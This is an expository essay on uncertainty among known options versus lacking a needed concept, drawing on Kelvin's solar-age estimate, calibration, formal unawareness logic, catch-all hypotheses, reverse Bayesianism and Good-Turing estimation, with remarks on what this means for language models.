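# Being unsure among known options versus lacking the concept the answer depends on

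## What is the difference between being unsure and lacking a concept?

A person who can't answer a question may have the right answer among the possibilities they are considering but be unsure which it is, or they may lack a concept the answer depends on. In the second case, weighing the same possibilities more carefully won't help them find the answer. Logicians, economists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have each studied part of this difference, mostly using different terms. It now matters in practice because language models, the programs behind chatbots that learn from large amounts of text, can produce a fluent answer in either case. People who rely on such a model would like to know whether it can signal when it lacks a concept, as well as when its confidence is low.

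### Kelvin and the age of the Sun

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, was in both positions at once in "On the Age of the Sun's Heat," an 1862 article in *Macmillan's Magazine*. He estimated how much heat the Sun could ever have had and compared it with the amount it loses each year. Burning the Sun's entire mass chemically would supply only about 3,000 years of heat at that rate. Small bodies falling together under gravity to form the Sun would release about 20 million years' worth if its density were uniform. The density probably was not uniform, and some heat must have escaped along the way, so Kelvin put the supply at anywhere from 10 million to 100 million years' worth. He concluded that the Sun had most probably not lit the Earth for 100 million years and had "almost certain[ly]" not done so for 500 million (reprinted in Thomson, *Popular Lectures and Addresses*, 1889).

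That range is ordinary uncertainty, because Kelvin knew which quantities he was unsure of and how far each could move the answer. *The Source of Solar Energy, ca. 1840-1910* (Kragh, 2016) reports that he let the specific heat of the Sun's material (the heat needed to warm a given weight of it by one degree) lie anywhere between 10 and 10,000 times that of water, so the Sun might take anywhere from 700 to 700,000 years to cool by 100 degrees. Such a wide range suggests that he did not have too much faith in his data.

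The Sun is 4.6 billion years old, a figure that Bahcall (2000), in *How the Sun Shines*, takes from the radioactive dating of meteorites. That is about nine times the limit Kelvin had called almost certain. Bahcall compares him to someone who uses battery life to estimate how long a friend's computer has been running, when the computer is plugged into the wall. Better figures for the battery would not have fixed that estimate, and better figures did not help Kelvin either. By 1887, as Kragh recounts, he had used a new measurement of sunlight and a more realistic density to narrow the Sun's past to no more than about 20 million years, which left him less uncertain but further from the truth.

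But Kelvin ended the 1862 article with a proviso that the Earth's inhabitants could not count on the Sun's heat for many million years more "unless sources now unknown to us are prepared in the great storehouse of creation." Such a source came to light in 1903, when Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde announced that radium salts constantly give off heat. In 1920 the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington argued that the Sun could shine by converting hydrogen into helium. This is nuclear fusion, the concept Kelvin lacked. Four hydrogen nuclei weigh slightly more than the helium nucleus they form, and the lost mass becomes energy. Hans Bethe worked out the reactions at the end of the 1930s.

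So Kelvin's proviso was about the right kind of gap, but it was a weaker warning than its fame suggests. He attached it to his forecast of the Sun's future but not to his estimate of the Sun's past, which rested on the same list of energy sources, and he did not widen any of his numbers to allow for it. He had also argued for gravity partly by elimination, on the ground that no other natural explanation except chemistry "can be conceived". That may well have been an accurate report of what he could conceive in 1862, but it gave no reason to rule out other sources of the Sun's energy.

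### Two forecasters who both say 50%

A simpler case shows why the difference is hard to see from outside. Suppose that two forecasting programs, in separate rooms, each output a probability every morning that a lamp will light that day. In the first room, a fair coin toss decides. In the second, the lamp lights exactly when a switch is up, which happens on half of the days, in no pattern. The second program's only inputs are the date and the room temperature, which are unrelated to the switch. Both programs output 50% every day.

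Both are perfectly calibrated. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the stated things turn out true. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes the usual check: gather all the predictions a model made with 30% confidence and see whether about 30% of them were correct, then do the same at other levels. In each room the lamp lights on half the days for which the program gave 50%. Write Y = 1 for a lit lamp and Z = 1 for a raised switch. In the second room

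P(Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) · P(Z = 1) + P(Y = 1 | Z = 0) · P(Z = 0) = 1 · ½ + 0 · ½ = ½,

which is what the coin gives. A cleverer score would not help, because anything computed from forecasts and outcomes alone has the same material to work on in both rooms: a column of 50s next to a column of random-looking results. The average squared error, for instance, is 0.25 in each.

The rooms differ because someone who could see the switch could predict the second lamp without error, while the first lamp would stay at 50% for any ordinary observer. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the same situation with a program that sorts items into two classes. The classes overlap when plotted on one measured feature, so some items seem equally likely to belong to either, but adding a second feature separates the classes completely.

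The example assumes that the proportion of days when the switch is up stays the same. If the switch were up on 80% of days next year, the second program's 50% would be wrong and its calibration would suffer. A missing factor can therefore show up as poor calibration when conditions change. But a bent coin would produce the same drift, so poor calibration does not identify a missing concept, and good calibration does not rule one out.

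Researchers commonly distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the thing itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the reasoner's lack of knowledge. More information reduces only the epistemic kind. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give each answer 50%, as with the coin, but can look the word up in a dictionary and learn that it means head.

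On that definition the second program's uncertainty is epistemic, since knowing about the switch would end it. But one of the main properties Valdenegro-Toro uses to recognise epistemic uncertainty is that it falls as the training set grows. Ten more years of dates, temperatures and lamps would leave the program's estimate at 50% and only make it surer that 50% was right. A learner with only those inputs cannot distinguish the switch from chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that "reducible" gets blurry here, because adding a feature changes the learning problem itself, whereas adding data does not. The usual formulas for splitting uncertainty into its two parts have the same problem.

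### Three conditions

A reasoner can be unsure only among the possibilities it can consider, which are called its hypothesis space. Kelvin's hypothesis space for the Sun's heat contained heat left over from the Sun's creation, chemical burning, and several versions of gravity turning into heat. Under ordinary uncertainty, a reasoner divides its belief among the possibilities in this space. If the true answer is outside it, the percentages can still add up to 100 and look normal.

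A reasoner can lack what it needs in three ways. The mildest is missing information, where the reasoner has the concept but hasn't been told the relevant value or fact. For example, someone who knows what heads and tails are but not what "kichwa" means needs only a one-word translation.

A constructible concept is one that a reasoner does not have ready but can use once someone explains it in terms the reasoner already knows. Fusion was plausibly such a concept for Kelvin, who knew about hydrogen, mass and heat. If someone had told him that hydrogen loses about 0.7% of its mass when it turns into a heavier element, and that the lost mass reappears as heat at a fixed and enormous rate, he might well have disbelieved it, but he would have understood it and could have redone his estimate of how long the Sun could shine. Bahcall reports that Eddington's version of this calculation allowed the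 Sun, in principle, to shine for about 100 billion years.

A factor is unrepresentable if changing it makes no difference to the reasoner's internal state, so that no output can depend on it. Suppose a camera records only brightness, and a red paint and a green paint register as equally bright. The pictures of the two paints match pixel for pixel, so no calculation on a picture can recover the colour. The switch in the second room is unrepresentable in the same way. A fact the reasoner hasn't been told also makes no difference to it, but somebody can supply that fact. There is no input through which to supply an unrepresentable factor, so the only remedy is to change the device.

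In 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous as a name for things "we don't know we don't know." The phrase doesn't distinguish between questions that nobody thought to ask, even though they had the words to ask them, and concepts that nobody had. Logicians and economists use a stricter term, "unawareness," for not having a possibility in mind at all, as opposed to doubting it. They also have a formal theory of what a reasoner in that state can know about its own state.

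A language model can lack a concept to a greater or lesser degree. The model turns the text it receives into long lists of numbers, its internal state, and computes its reply from them, so it can form an idea from a description even if the idea never appeared in its training text. If a user writes that a "dorn" is a debt that halves every time the debtor sleeps, a capable model can work out that a quarter of a dorn remains after two nights. The model had no concept of a dorn before reading the definition, but it already had the concepts of debt, halving and sleep that it needed to form one.

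A model can lack a concept to different degrees and in different ways. One new idea may need a sentence of explanation, and another may need several pages with worked examples. A model may apply an idea correctly when the question mentions it but never bring it up unprompted, which for a user with a real problem is much the same as not having it. Or it may repeat the definition but get the consequences wrong. Asking whether a model lacks a concept therefore means asking what it can do with a stated amount of help. People can type in most factors they can describe, and most descriptions will change a language model's state somehow. Factors that a system cannot represent at all are easier to find in devices with narrow, fixed inputs, such as the camera or the lamp program, so a result about such a device does not carry over to a language model without further argument.

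### A caveat on everything and a caveat on one answer

A model that lacks a concept its answer depends on might add "I may be missing something" to its reply. This warning is informative only if the model adds it more often when it lacks such a concept than when it doesn't. If the model adds it to every reply, the warning is true, but it doesn't help readers tell which answers are affected.

If 100 of 1,000 questions depend on a concept the model lacks, putting a caveat on every answer doesn't help the reader tell which ones are affected. Each answer still has a 10% chance of being affected. A model that flags only some answers can be far more useful, even if it makes many mistakes. For example, if it outputs "this answer depends on something I lack" on 80 of those 100 questions and on 90 of the other 900, a flagged answer has a 47% chance of being affected (80 of 170), while an unflagged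 one has a chance of about 2% (20 of 830).

Researchers often summarise this kind of sorting with the AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). It is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Putting the caveat on everything scores 0.5 because every comparison is a tie. The selective flag in the example scores 0.85. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits, showed it pictures of clothing, and used the spread of its predicted probabilities to tell the two sorts of picture apart. The AUROC was 0.97, but the network still classified some items of clothing as digits with very little uncertainty. The contents of the clothing pictures did reach the network's internal state, so the test is not evidence about factors the network cannot represent.

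At least one person has given a selective signal about a concept he did not yet have. In 1899 the geologist Chamberlin published a reply to Kelvin's arguments for a young Earth, and he doubted different arguments in different ways. He questioned identifiable assumptions in an argument from the tides, such as how quickly the Moon had formed, and proposed alternatives. When he turned to the argument from the Sun's heat, he asked whether anyone knew enough about matter under the conditions of the Sun's interior to say that "no unrecognized sources of heat reside there." He suggested that atoms could hold enormous energies and that conditions at the Sun's centre might set some of them free. He never had a theory of fusion, but he had located the gap in what was known and had a reason to suspect that the missing heat source was large.

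Kelvin's proviso falls somewhere between the blanket caveat and this. He specified what might be missing, an energy source, which is more than "I may be wrong". But he gave no reason to think that one existed, and he could have added the same proviso to any forecast about anything that burns. Radioactivity later turned up as a candidate, but by Newcomb's account Kelvin never agreed that it could supply enough energy to give the geologists the time they wanted.

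Chamberlin is only one case, chosen in hindsight. Many people must have suspected unknown causes where there were none, and few historians write about them. Chamberlin also had a good reason to suspect that something was missing, because the geological record appeared to require far more time than the physicists would allow. The second lamp program has no such conflict, since its forecasts match its record of outcomes perfectly.

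A signal can also seem to detect missing concepts when it only tracks difficulty. A model that flags whatever it finds difficult will flag many questions whose concepts it lacks, because those are often difficult. Its AUROC could be excellent when those questions are compared with easy ones, even though the flag reflects only low confidence. The test should instead compare them with questions on which the model is equally unsure but has every concept it needs, such as the outcome of a coin toss or the meaning of "kichwa".

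## Can a reasoner know that it lacks a concept without having it?

The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger described two ways of being stuck on a question in his essay "An Approach to Explanation" (1962). A person is in a p-predicament when they believe a question has a right answer but see a decisive objection to every answer they can think of. They are in a b-predicament when the question has a right answer that they cannot conceive. One of Bromberger's questions was why tea kettles hum just before the water boils. Someone who has ruled out the lid, the spout and the stove, and has no other ideas, is in a p-predicament. If they cannot conceive of steam bubbles collapsing in cooler water, they are in a b-predicament too.

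A person can be in either predicament without the other. Someone who thought of the bubbles and rejected them for a bad reason is only in a p-predicament. Kelvin was arguably only in a b-predicament, because he was content with gravity as the source of the Sun's heat and could not have come up with fusion.

People can usually tell when they are in a p-predicament, since it depends only on what they believe and what they can think of. A b-predicament also depends on the right answer, which they can't think of. It is harder to say whether anyone can know that they are in a b-predicament. Economists and logicians have worked on a formal version of this question since the 1980s.

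### A proof that the standard model leaves no room for unawareness

Economists usually model knowledge with a set of states, Ω, each a complete description of one way the world might be. An event is a set of states, so "it rains" is the set of all states in which it rains. In each state, a person considers some states possible and knows an event if it is true in all of them. K(E) is the set of states in which the person knows event E, and U(E) is the set in which they are unaware of it. The sign ¬ means "not", ∅ is the empty set, and A ⊆ B means that B is true whenever A is.

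Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, asked whether a model like this can describe someone who has not thought of a possibility. One of their examples is a man who is having a house built and doesn't foresee that city regulations might forbid the driveway where he wants it. Let E be the event that the regulations forbid it. They put three conditions on unawareness:

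- Plausibility: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) and U(E) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(E)). If he is unaware of E, he doesn't know E, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know it.
- KU introspection: K(U(E)) = ∅. He never knows that he is unaware of E, because to know that he would have to have E in mind.
- AU introspection: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). If he is unaware of E, he is also unaware of being unaware of it.

They then add a standard assumption about knowledge called necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω. It means that he always knows the trivial truth, the event that is true in every state, such as "it is raining or it isn't". From these four assumptions the result follows in four steps:

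U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) (AU introspection)

U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) (plausibility)

¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) (KU introspection)

¬K(Ω) = ∅ (necessitation)

The second step applies plausibility to the event U(E) instead of E. The man is unaware of his own unawareness, so he doesn't know that he doesn't know that he is unaware of E. In the third step, K(U(E)) is empty, so "he does not know that he is unaware of E" is true in every state and is the same event as Ω. By necessitation, he knows Ω in every state. But by the second step, he would not know it in any state where he is unaware of E. U(E) is therefore empty for every E, which means he is never unaware of anything.

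The third step of the model doesn't describe a person accurately. "He does not know that he is unaware of the driveway rule" is a statement about driveway rules, so someone who has never thought of such rules shouldn't be able to know it. But the model represents a statement only by the states in which it is true. This one is true in all of them, so in the model it is the same statement as "it is raining or it isn't".

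The same thing happens in a smaller example that Dekel and colleagues adapt from Sherlock Holmes. A dog barks if a human intruder comes, and a cat howls if a dog intrudes. One night there is no noise, but Watson fails to conclude that nobody came, so he still considers all three cases possible. He doesn't know that there was a human intruder, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, which looks like unawareness. But this happens only when nobody came, so "Watson is unaware of the human intruder" and "nobody came" are the same event in the model. Watson is aware of that event, because in all three cases he knows that he doesn't know that nobody came. The model therefore makes him aware of his own unawareness, which he was supposed to be unaware of.

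Giving up necessitation alone doesn't help much. If a person who knows an event also knows everything that follows from it, the three conditions still imply that anyone who is unaware of a single thing knows nothing. Even without that assumption, if a person who is aware of something always knows the trivial truth, then anyone who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

### What the later theories give up

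Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to two assumptions behind the standard model. The first is that every statement is either true or false in every state. The second is that anyone who knows one statement must also know any other statement that is true in exactly the same states, and likewise for awareness.

In 1988, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern had already published a model without the second assumption. They gave each person a list of the sentences that the person is aware of. A person implicitly knows whatever is true in all the states they consider possible, and explicitly knows it only if it is also on their list. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, illustrates this with the owner of a firm worth $100 a share. The owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that could lower the price by $20, but has never thought of an innovation that could raise it by $20. "The innovation will happen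 or it won't" is true in every state, so the owner knows it implicitly. He doesn't know it explicitly because no sentence about the innovation is on his list, so necessitation fails for explicit knowledge.

Schipper finds implicit knowledge hard to interpret. He compares it to Newton announcing that he knew the theory of relativity but was unfortunately not aware of it. The objection seems right if the model is meant to describe what a person could use to make a decision, but it matters less if implicit knowledge is only a formal device for the modeller.

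Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, instead dropped the assumption that every statement is true or false in every state. Their theory has several sets of states, ordered by how much the states describe. In the share example, the richest set describes both the lawsuit and the innovation, two poorer sets describe one each, and the poorest describes neither. The buyer reasons with the set that describes only the innovation, where the statement that the lawsuit happens is neither true nor false. If two states in the richest set differ only in whether the lawsuit happens, they correspond to a single state in the buyer's set.

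All three conditions on unawareness, as listed in *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper 2011), hold in this theory, but the proof no longer shows that U(E) is empty. "He does not know that he is unaware of E" is now true only in the states that can describe E. Knowing this event amounts to being aware of E, so not knowing it amounts to being unaware of E. The third step therefore gives U(E), and the chain proves only that U(E) ⊆ U(E).

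Others have tried to keep the standard model. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that necessitation is the assumption to revise, and *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) also avoids the theorem by slightly weakening one axiom. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, make a more basic objection. They distinguish states that describe situations the modeller thinks could really occur from states included only to represent what the person considers possible. The arguments for the three conditions support them only in states of the first sort, but the proof needs them to hold in every state.

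Fritz and Lederman support this with a three-state model in which only one state is real. In the real state, the person considers the other two possible and is unaware of some event E. Necessitation holds in every state, and all three conditions hold in the real one. KU introspection fails in one of the other states, where the person would know that they were unaware of E, but no one uses that state to predict what a real person knows.

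So the theorem shows that four assumptions can't all hold in every state if anyone is ever unaware of anything, not that unawareness is incoherent. There is no agreement on which assumptions to relax. More importantly for the question of missing concepts, none of the repairs by Fagin and Halpern, Heifetz and colleagues, or Fritz and Lederman depends on a real person explicitly knowing "I am unaware of E" for a particular E.

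These models also apply to people who have the relevant concept. The buyer presumably knows what a lawsuit is but hasn't thought of one. Fritz and Lederman distinguish attending to something from having the concepts needed to conceive of it, and both from being able to process it. A reminder can fix inattention, but someone who lacks a constructible concept needs an explanation. The formal theories mostly treat inattention and lacking a concept alike, so they can show what a reasoner can consistently know about its own gaps, but not which kind of gap it has.

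### Knowing that there is something

Someone who is unaware of E cannot know "I am unaware of E", but can still know "there is something I am unaware of", because that sentence doesn't mention E. In *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (2018, dating from 2006), Halpern and Rêgo extended Fagin and Halpern's logic to express the second sentence by adding the quantifier ∃x, "there is some x", where x ranges over sentences. If A means "is aware of", then ∃x ¬A(x) means that there is some sentence the person is not aware of.

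Their example has an investor, a broker and a single state, which is the only one that either of them considers possible. Two sentences are true in it. Sentence p is that the Nasdaq index is more likely to rise than fall tomorrow, and q is that Amazon will announce a huge increase in earnings tomorrow. The investor's list contains p and one other sentence:

S: ∃x (the broker is aware of x, and the investor is not).

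The broker's list contains p, q and some sentences about who is aware of q. The investor's list doesn't contain q, so "the broker is aware of q and the investor is not" is true. That makes S true, because q is an example of such an x. S is then true in every state the investor considers possible and is on his list, so he explicitly knows it. The sentence about q is also true in every state he considers possible, but he doesn't explicitly know it because it isn't on his list. He knows that the broker has thought of something he hasn't, but he doesn't know this about any particular thing.

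In this example, the broker knows that he is aware of q and that the investor is not. But he doesn't explicitly know the more general statement, S, because S isn't on his list. Halpern and Rêgo acknowledge that this may seem unreasonable and offer extra conditions that would rule it out.

The example shows that such knowledge is consistent, but the investor has it only because the modellers put S on his list. A real person needs a reason to believe S. Halpern and Rêgo mention a family doctor who refers a patient to an oncologist, knowing that the oncologist is aware of things that could help and that he is unaware of himself. He believes this because of what he knows about the oncologist's training. Past surprises could also be a reason. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, cites an argument by Simon Grant and John Quiggin that people who have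 repeatedly discovered things they hadn't thought of should infer that there may be more.

In the first version of the logic, under the usual assumptions about knowledge and awareness, a person could not be unsure whether they were unaware of anything. Halpern and Rêgo (2009) fixed this flaw in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* by letting different states have different languages. A person who is unsure considers at least two states possible, one whose language contains only sentences they are aware of and one whose language contains something more. The extra terms work as labels for concepts the person doesn't have, and swapping two of these labels doesn't change what the person knows.

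Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, call these labels "shadow propositions" and show that a person can connect them to ordinary facts. Suppose that someone is aware only of p and considers two states possible. In the first, p is true and there is a shadow proposition. The second contains no proposition other than p. They therefore know that if they are unaware of something, p is true. If p is false in the second state, they also know the converse, so if they learned that p is true, they could conclude that they are unaware of something.

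Chamberlin's doubts about the Sun can be read in this way. He had no concept of fusion, but if the geologists were right about the age of the Earth, the known sources of heat could not have kept the Sun shining that long. The logic therefore allows a warning that applies to some answers and not others, if the reasoner has a fact like p.

### Whether a description already counts

The investor can't say which concept he lacks. He would need a way to distinguish it from the other concepts he lacks. A bare label can't do this because labels are interchangeable, but a description might. For example, Kelvin could have spoken of "whatever powers the Sun", which picks out fusion and nothing else. Schipper describes people who can reason about "the object that turned up in the third period" before anyone has drawn an object and without any idea what it will be.

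One objection is that somebody who can describe a concept this well already has part of it. Kelvin knew that the missing thing would have to be a lasting source of heat, either inside the Sun or reaching it from outside. On this view, he had a sketchy version of the concept of fusion, so he didn't know of a concept that he lacked.

Halpern and Rêgo accept much of this. They want a person to be able to have partial information about something that person is unaware of, such as that somebody else knows it to be true. They expect that a person will eventually have enough of this information to communicate about the thing, and that people will then name it and add it to their language. They leave open how the language changes when this happens.

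But a description can pick out the right thing without helping to answer the question. "Whatever powers the Sun" gave Kelvin no way to calculate how much heat a kilogram of hydrogen could supply, which he needed to correct his estimate of the Sun's age. The phrase would also have fitted gravity if gravity had been the source, so he couldn't tell from it that he needed a new concept. "Partial possession" is therefore a fair name for what he had, as long as it doesn't imply that he could have done the calculation. A reasoner can know that something with a certain role is missing well before it can use the missing concept to work anything out.

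A name conveys even less about a missing concept than a description does, but it makes the gap easy to notice. In a footnote, Dekel and colleagues consider the statement that a doctor fifty years earlier was unaware of AIDS. They mean she didn't foresee such a disease. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would certainly have known that she didn't know, and their plausibility condition would not have applied to her.

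Questions put to a language model can differ in the same way. If a user asks what a "dorn" is, the prompt contains the unfamiliar word, and the model only has to detect that it has no meaning for that word. If the answer depends on dorns but the question never mentions them, the prompt contains no unfamiliar word to detect. Kelvin's question about the age of the Sun was of the second kind, so a model's success at spotting made-up words would be weak evidence that it could have noticed what he missed.

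## How much probability should be kept for possibilities nobody has thought of?

A doctor has a patient with a fever and thinks the cause is either flu, with probability 0.6, or a cold, with probability 0.4. These numbers add up to 1, so they leave no probability for a disease she has never heard of. The usual solution is to add a hypothesis that the cause is something not on the list. The philosopher Abner Shimony named this hypothesis the catch-all in 1970. If the doctor gives the catch-all 0.1 and shrinks the other probabilities in proportion, she has 0.54 for flu and 0.36 for a cold.

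### A hypothesis with no content

It is hard to justify the 0.1, and even harder to revise it. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the patient develops a rash, which happens to 2% of people with flu and 1% of people with a cold. The doctor also needs L, the chance of a rash given "something else":

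P(something else | rash) = 0.1 · L / (0.54 · 0.02 + 0.36 · 0.01 + 0.1 · L)

The probability of the catch-all rises to 78% if L is one half and falls to 0.7% if L is one in a thousand. The words "something else" give her no reason to prefer either figure.

Many philosophers have concluded that the catch-all should not have a definite probability. Shimony wanted calculations to cover only the hypotheses under investigation. In 2016, Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed his idea into open-minded Bayesianism, in which the catch-all gets either an unspecified probability or none. The doctor can still compare flu with a cold, since the rash makes flu three times as probable as a cold whatever L is.

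She can also add a disease later and use the old evidence to judge it. Suppose a colleague mentions measles, and she decides it deserved a probability of 5% before the rash, leaving 57% for flu and 38% for a cold. If 90% of measles patients get a rash, the probability of measles is now about 75%, with flu at 19% and a cold at 6%. Flu is still three times as probable as a cold.

But until somebody mentions measles, the method gives her no estimate of whether the cause is on her list, so it can't warn her that the cause may be missing. The method also lacks a guarantee that standard Bayesians have. If a standard Bayesian's list includes the truth from the start, then with enough evidence their forecasts will come to match those of the true hypothesis. Sterkenburg and De Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, prove that Wenmackers and Romeijn's version loses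 this guarantee, and they offer a variant that keeps a form of it.

The rash might still make the doctor suspicious, because it had only a 1.6% chance on her original list and she can imagine a disease that makes rashes common. She has a rough idea of what the missing hypothesis would have to explain, as Chamberlin did with the Sun. The low probability wouldn't be enough by itself. Any particular sequence of 20 coin tosses has a chance of about one in a million, and nobody takes that as a sign of an unknown force.

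De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that people can sometimes assign a sensible probability to the catch-all without knowing what is in it. Her example is someone who receives a wrapped book and has thought of novels and poetry but has never heard of short stories. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think the book is probably neither a novel nor poetry. But a person can also understand both listed options perfectly and have no idea which is more likely.

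The recipient's evidence is about the friend who gave the book, so it supports only a general caveat about books from that friend, even though the case seems to refute the claim that a catch-all is always hopeless.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) instead puts every reasonable hypothesis on the list from the start. Each hypothesis H gets the prior probability 2^(−K(H)), where K(H) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that expresses it. A 10-bit hypothesis gets about one in a thousand and a 20-bit one about one in a million. Any "new" theory was already on the list, so the problem is "formally solved". Nobody can follow this method exactly, because no program can compute K for every hypothesis. The method also wouldn't help the second lamp program, which still couldn't distinguish the hidden switch from a coin.

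### Keeping the old ratios

Suppose the doctor does learn of a new disease. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for revising her old probabilities, which they called reverse Bayesianism. It adds the new possibility and keeps the ratios among the old ones, just as ordinary Bayesian updating keeps the ratios among the possibilities that remain after evidence rules others out.

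The doctor started with 0.6 for flu and 0.4 for a cold. If she gives the new disease 0.5, she must split the remaining 0.5 between the other two in the same 3-to-2 ratio, so flu falls to 0.3 and a cold to 0.2. In general, if the new possibility gets probability q, she multiplies each old probability by 1 − q. The rule doesn't determine q, so she has to base it on something else, such as a count of recent cases.

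Splitting an old possibility works differently from adding a new one. If she learns that flu comes in two strains, she divides flu's 0.6 between them as she sees fit and leaves a cold at 0.4. De Canson also describes splitting every possibility on the list at once. The person with the wrapped book might realise that it could be a hardback or a paperback, which splits both "novel" and "poetry".

When the list includes the catch-all "something else", adding a new disease also splits an existing option, because the disease's probability comes out of the catch-all. If the doctor had reserved 0.1 for "something else", hearing of the disease could give it at most 0.1, and she would need evidence to raise it to 0.5. A doctor who goes straight to 0.5 has either learned more than the disease's name or previously reserved too little.

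### When a discovery changes the old ratios

Philosophers disagree about reverse Bayesianism. De Canson counts Wenmackers and Romeijn among its defenders, and Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson among those who reject it. The main objection is that learning of a new possibility can provide evidence about the old ones.

Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, gives the example of a card player whose opponent makes moves that make no sense under the rules he knows. He thinks she is probably irrational. Then he discovers that the game has two variants. He hasn't learned the rules of either, but it now seems much more likely that she is playing sensibly by the rules she has in mind. The discovery has changed the relative probability of two possibilities he already had in mind, that she is rational and that she is irrational.

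Halpern and Piermont's model, which includes placeholders for concepts a person lacks, can produce this kind of shift. Suppose the player assigns probability 0.7 to a state in which he knows everything relevant and his opponent is irrational, and 0.3 to one in which he is missing something and she is rational. When he discovers the variants, he learns that he was missing something, which rules out the first state. His probability that she is irrational drops from 0.7 to zero, although nobody has told him anything about her.

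The philosopher Anna Mahtani has raised another difficulty. The rule can give different results depending on how the same possibility is described. Suppose the doctor believes that flu patients need isolation and cold patients don't. On her original list, only flu requires isolation, so "the patient needs isolation" and "the patient has flu" both have probability 0.6. Now she learns of a new disease that also requires isolation and gives it a probability of 0.5. If she keeps the 3 to 2 ratio of flu to a cold, flu falls to 0.3 and a cold to 0.2, and the probability that the patient needs isolation rises to 0.8. If she instead keeps the 3 to 2 ratio of isolation to a cold, isolation stays at 0.6 and a cold at 0.4, and flu falls to 0.1.

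A defender can reply that the ratios should hold only on the assumption that one of the old possibilities is true. Under that assumption, needing isolation still means having flu, and the first calculation is correct. This reply works when it is clear which old possibilities have kept their meaning, as flu and a cold have here. It would be unclear after a discovery that changes how someone understands the old list.

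Piermont's own proposal, extended Bayesianism, keeps part of the rule by separating two steps. The reasoner first divides each old possibility's probability among its more detailed versions, keeping the total the same, and then updates on the evidence in the normal way. In his example, a patient may have disease A, B or C, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The doctor tells him that C has two variants and that his tests rule out the second. If he splits C's probability evenly, each variant gets 1/8. Removing the second variant leaves a total of 7/8, and rescaling gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for the first variant of C.

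If the patient had instead put 0.05 on the first variant and 0.2 on the second, he would end with 0.625 for A, 0.3125 for B and 0.0625 for C. A remains twice as probable as B with either split, because the news didn't rule out any part of A or B. On Piermont's account, the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities can change only if the evidence rules out part of at least one of them. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which the reasoner becomes aware of something but the evidence rules nothing out.

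This allows for the card player's case, since discovering the variants can count as evidence. But the more a discovery splits up the old possibilities, the less the theory constrains the new probabilities. If someone learns a fact about an entirely new dimension, every old possibility contains some cases that fit the fact and some that don't. Extended Bayesianism then requires only that whatever had probability zero keeps it. Piermont compares such a discovery to a paradigm shift.

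Fusion would have been a discovery of this kind for Kelvin. His probabilities for different ages of the Sun all depended on gravity as the heat source, and he would have had no reason to preserve the ratio between his probabilities for 20 million and 100 million years once he learned of a stronger source. So someone can follow Piermont's rule exactly and still have no idea beforehand how far a missing concept would change the answer.

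Karni and Vierø extended their theory in 2017 to people who expect that they may become aware of something new. Such people can take this into account when choosing, even though they can't describe what they might discover. Schipper notes that this model covers only the discovery of new outcomes. His own work covers new objects that turn up one after another, for which one can base the probability of something new on a record of past surprises.

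### Estimating the chance of something new

Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds in a wood, and 30 species appear in her notes exactly once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species she hasn't recorded is about 30/1,000, or 3%. This method is called Good–Turing estimation. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. One explanation of why language models make up facts also uses it.

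If the order of the sightings doesn't matter, each of the 1,000 birds is equally likely to have come last. Thirty of them are the only one of their species in the notes, so any of those would have been a new species if it had come last. The chance that the last bird was new is therefore 3%, and the chance for the next one should be nearly the same. This estimate covers all the unseen species together and doesn't depend on what any of them is like.

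Schipper studies a family of rules that start from a person's opinions as well as the record. After T observations of k different kinds,

P(the next is a new kind) = (α · k + θ) / (T + θ).

The number θ reflects how strongly the person expected new kinds at the start, and α reflects how much each new kind makes them expect more. With α = 0 and θ = 1, the formula becomes a rule that Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838. It gives the birdwatcher a chance of 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%, however many species she has seen. With α = 0.3 and θ = 1, the chance is about 3.1% if she has seen 100 species.

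The probability that the next observation is of a species already seen n times is (n − α)/(T + θ). Observing a new species raises T but doesn't change n for any old species, so the ratios among the old species' probabilities stay the same. These rules therefore satisfy reverse Bayesianism. Schipper shows that not every rule that ignores the order of observations does.

Good–Turing estimation works only if new observations are drawn from the same population in the same way as the earlier ones. The birdwatcher's 3% applies to the next bird in the same wood, not to a bird in a wood on another continent. The method also can't help with a question like Kelvin's, because he had only one Sun and no series of similar problems in which to count how often an unknown energy source had turned up.

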